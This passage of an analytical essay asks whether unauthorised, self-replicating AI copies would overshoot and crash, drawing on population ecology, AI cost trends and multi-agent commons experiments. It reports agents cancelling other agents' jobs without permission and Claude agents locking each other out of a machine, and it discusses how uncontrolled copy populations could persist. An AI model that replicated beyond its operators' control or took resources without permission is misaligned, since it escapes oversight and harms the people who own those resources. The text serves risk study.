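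However, the smaller model must still be able to replicate. In Anthropic's tests, the models that fit on household devices could not complete the whole replication cycle. Once a population has moved to the smallest workable model and slowed down as far as it can, it cannot reduce its needs any further in the next shortage. Until then, being able to reduce them makes a crash less likely.

### The ceiling moves

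Overgrazing lowered the number of reindeer that St Matthew Island could feed, whereas better software lets the same computers run more copies.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

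If the whole 13-fold saving came from needing less computing, 1,000 machines that held one copy each would support 13,000 equally capable copies a year later. The real gain is smaller because part of the saving comes from cheaper chips, which don't help machines that already exist. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of AI falls six times as fast as the cost of computing in general. That implies that the cost of computing falls about 1.5-fold a year, which leaves a roughly 8.5-fold saving from better models, better software and lower profit margins.

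Other estimates are lower still. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 listed prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell only about twofold a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models use many more tokens to reason through a problem.

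Roodman and Bye's measure is more relevant to the ceiling, since a copy that only needs to do a fixed job can use the cheapest model that does it. But copies that face harder targets might use more tokens on each attempt, and Zhu's result shows how that can cancel the savings.

The table compares a fixed ceiling with a generous case in which the ceiling starts at 10 million copies and rises 13-fold a year, doubling every 3.2 months. In both cases, the population starts with one copy.

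| Population doubles every | Time to reach a fixed ceiling | Time to reach the rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 23 hours | 23 hours |
| 3 days | 70 days | 72 days |
| Month | 23 months | 34 months |
| 4 months | 93 months | Never, while the trend lasts |

As with growth in the supply of chips, the rising ceiling helps only populations that grow slowly. A 13-fold gain allows 3.7 more doublings, which a population doubling daily would use up in less than four days.

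The trend can't last forever on a fixed set of machines, because even the most efficient program needs some memory and energy. It is already slowing for any one level of performance, where Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition lowers the price.

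Greater efficiency can also let copies run on machines that could not host them before, such as home computers. But other people benefit from cheaper AI too, and may fill the machines with their own work. Overall, collapse is less likely while efficiency keeps improving, because the limit on the number of copies keeps rising. When improvement stops, the limit becomes fixed again at a higher level.

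### Would copies hold back?

Unlike reindeer, AI agents could measure the supply of machines, predict when it will run out, and stop multiplying in time. In overshoot models, growth responds only to current or past conditions. Foresight would break that assumption, and the population could level off instead of crashing.

People have foresight too, and still overfish. The economist H. Scott Gordon analysed the reason in 1954, and Garrett Hardin made it famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. A fisher keeps all of each extra fish but shares the loss from a smaller stock with everyone else. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can protect shared resources if they monitor use and punish overuse, with penalties that rise for repeat offenders.

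Restraint is harder to sustain among copies that reproduce, because it works only if no lineage gains by spreading faster. Suppose 99 percent of a population belongs to a lineage that holds its growth to 5 percent a day, and 1 percent belongs to one that grows by 10 percent. After 99 days the two lineages are the same size, and from then on the faster one is in the majority. If the restrained copies stop at half the ceiling, the others fill the rest.

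GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can solve the simpler problem, in which the agents don't reproduce. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that the agents share a pool of up to 100 units, such as fish in a lake, for at most 12 rounds. In each round they choose how much to take, and whatever is left doubles, up to 100. If fewer than five units remain, the pool collapses.

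Five agents can safely take ten units each per round from a pool of 100, because the remaining 50 double before the next round. If one of them takes 20 instead and the rest don't react, the pool falls to 80, then 40, and is empty in the third round. The greedy agent ends up with about 53 units, compared with the 120 it could have had by taking ten in each of twelve rounds. So even a selfish agent should hold back, unless it expects the others to make up for its greed by taking less.

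*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that all but a small fraction of models in the original experiments failed to keep the resource going, mainly because they didn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Agents in later work did better when researchers made them consider future consequences explicitly.

Those results are from older models, but newer ones have made similar mistakes. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve that refilled fastest when it was partly full. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent's goal was to keep its own electricity running. Agents could store energy or reduce their demand, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others took.

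All three groups preserved the reserve as long as total demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 10 or 20 percent higher, they drew it down too far. In the 20 percent case, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the fastest refill rate, and the reserve dropped below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. After that it refilled more slowly, and the agents had less power later.

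Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would keep the reserve going if they gave reasonable weight to the future. The AI agents behaved more like impatient ones. The experiment was a hard test, since the agents had no way to make an agreement, and the models weren't the most capable available. But better reasoning may not be enough. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride in games where everyone benefits from what each player contributes.

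Agents that can make rules have a different problem, because they may not pass the rules that would save the group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a GovSim fishery could write laws as short programs and vote on them. The laws could fine agents, move fish between them or remove a member. In one version, the fishery could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing someone, but almost never passed them. The researchers could shift this tendency. A population of copies that had already passed its limit would face the same choice about which copies should stop running.

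### One coordinator or many agents

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for something limited. Either one agent, the coordinator, served everyone, or each person had a separate agent. Only some teams of separate agents could exchange messages.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the value of the work completed as a share of the highest possible value. The last row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

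| What the agents shared | One coordinator | Team with messages | Team with the best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI computing | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| A queue for adding code changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Teams that could not send messages reached only 7 percent with the computing budget, but in the clinic, where agents could also leave shared notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

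The teams with a computing budget often failed by doing too little. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Other agents started jobs they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so taking resources from others was not clearly a losing strategy.

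This is good evidence that separate agents can waste a shared resource, but only indirect evidence about overshoot. The budget was a fixed amount for one night, so the agents could not damage a future supply. The agents also worked for people with different goals, while copies of one system might all have the same goal.

The problem can be fixed. Adding a lead agent improved teams of every size that shared a computing budget, and clearer instructions were enough in the clinic. But someone has to give the instructions or appoint the lead, and Paliskara and colleagues note that teams that form on their own may have neither. A population of unauthorised copies that relied on a lead would also be easier to stop, because defenders could shut down the lead.

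### Are identical copies better at cooperating?

Copies of an AI model may be better able than animals or people to restrain their growth collectively. Two copies given the same facts will usually reach similar conclusions, so a copy can expect the others to do as it does, whether it holds back or takes more. Animals and people can't rely on this. A rule built into the model's weights could also pass unchanged through many generations.

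Experiments support only part of this. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game in which players choose how much to contribute to a common fund. They told each model that it was playing either against another AI agent or against itself. Which of these a model was told significantly changed how much it cooperated, but the change could be in either direction. The four agents that drained the shared energy reserve were also copies of one model, though they couldn't see each other's decisions.

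AI agents that think alike can waste capacity by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents with identical instructions choosing between two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, so eight were possible. After hearing that a job had succeeded at A, all nine sometimes chose A, completing six jobs and leaving B idle. If each had picked at random, choosing A with a probability of 81 percent and B otherwise, they would have completed 7.3 jobs on average. In *Adaptive Load Balancing*, a much earlier study of simple learning programs, those that shared information likewise all chose the least busy resource and quickly overloaded it.

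Identical copies are probably better than animals at following a common rule, if they have one and know that the others follow it. They are worse at taking different roles when the best plan requires it. Copies with the same weights can also have different goals, as happened when three Claude agents locked each other out of a machine. And a single person who gives one copy different instructions can create a faster-replicating lineage that makes restraint fail. Foresight could still prevent a collapse if the copies have one coordinator, but it is a weak safeguard if no one controls them.

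### What still applies

A population of copies compounds as long as additions exceed losses, even if some copies slow down or pause. Its hosts can run only a limited number of copies, however efficient the models become, because every running copy needs some memory and power.

The same delay matters more for AI copies than for animals because the copies can double much faster. A ten-day delay is about 1 percent of the doubling time of the reindeer on St Matthew Island. For copies that double every three days, it is 3.3 doubling times, which is long enough to cause lasting cycles in the delayed logistic model.
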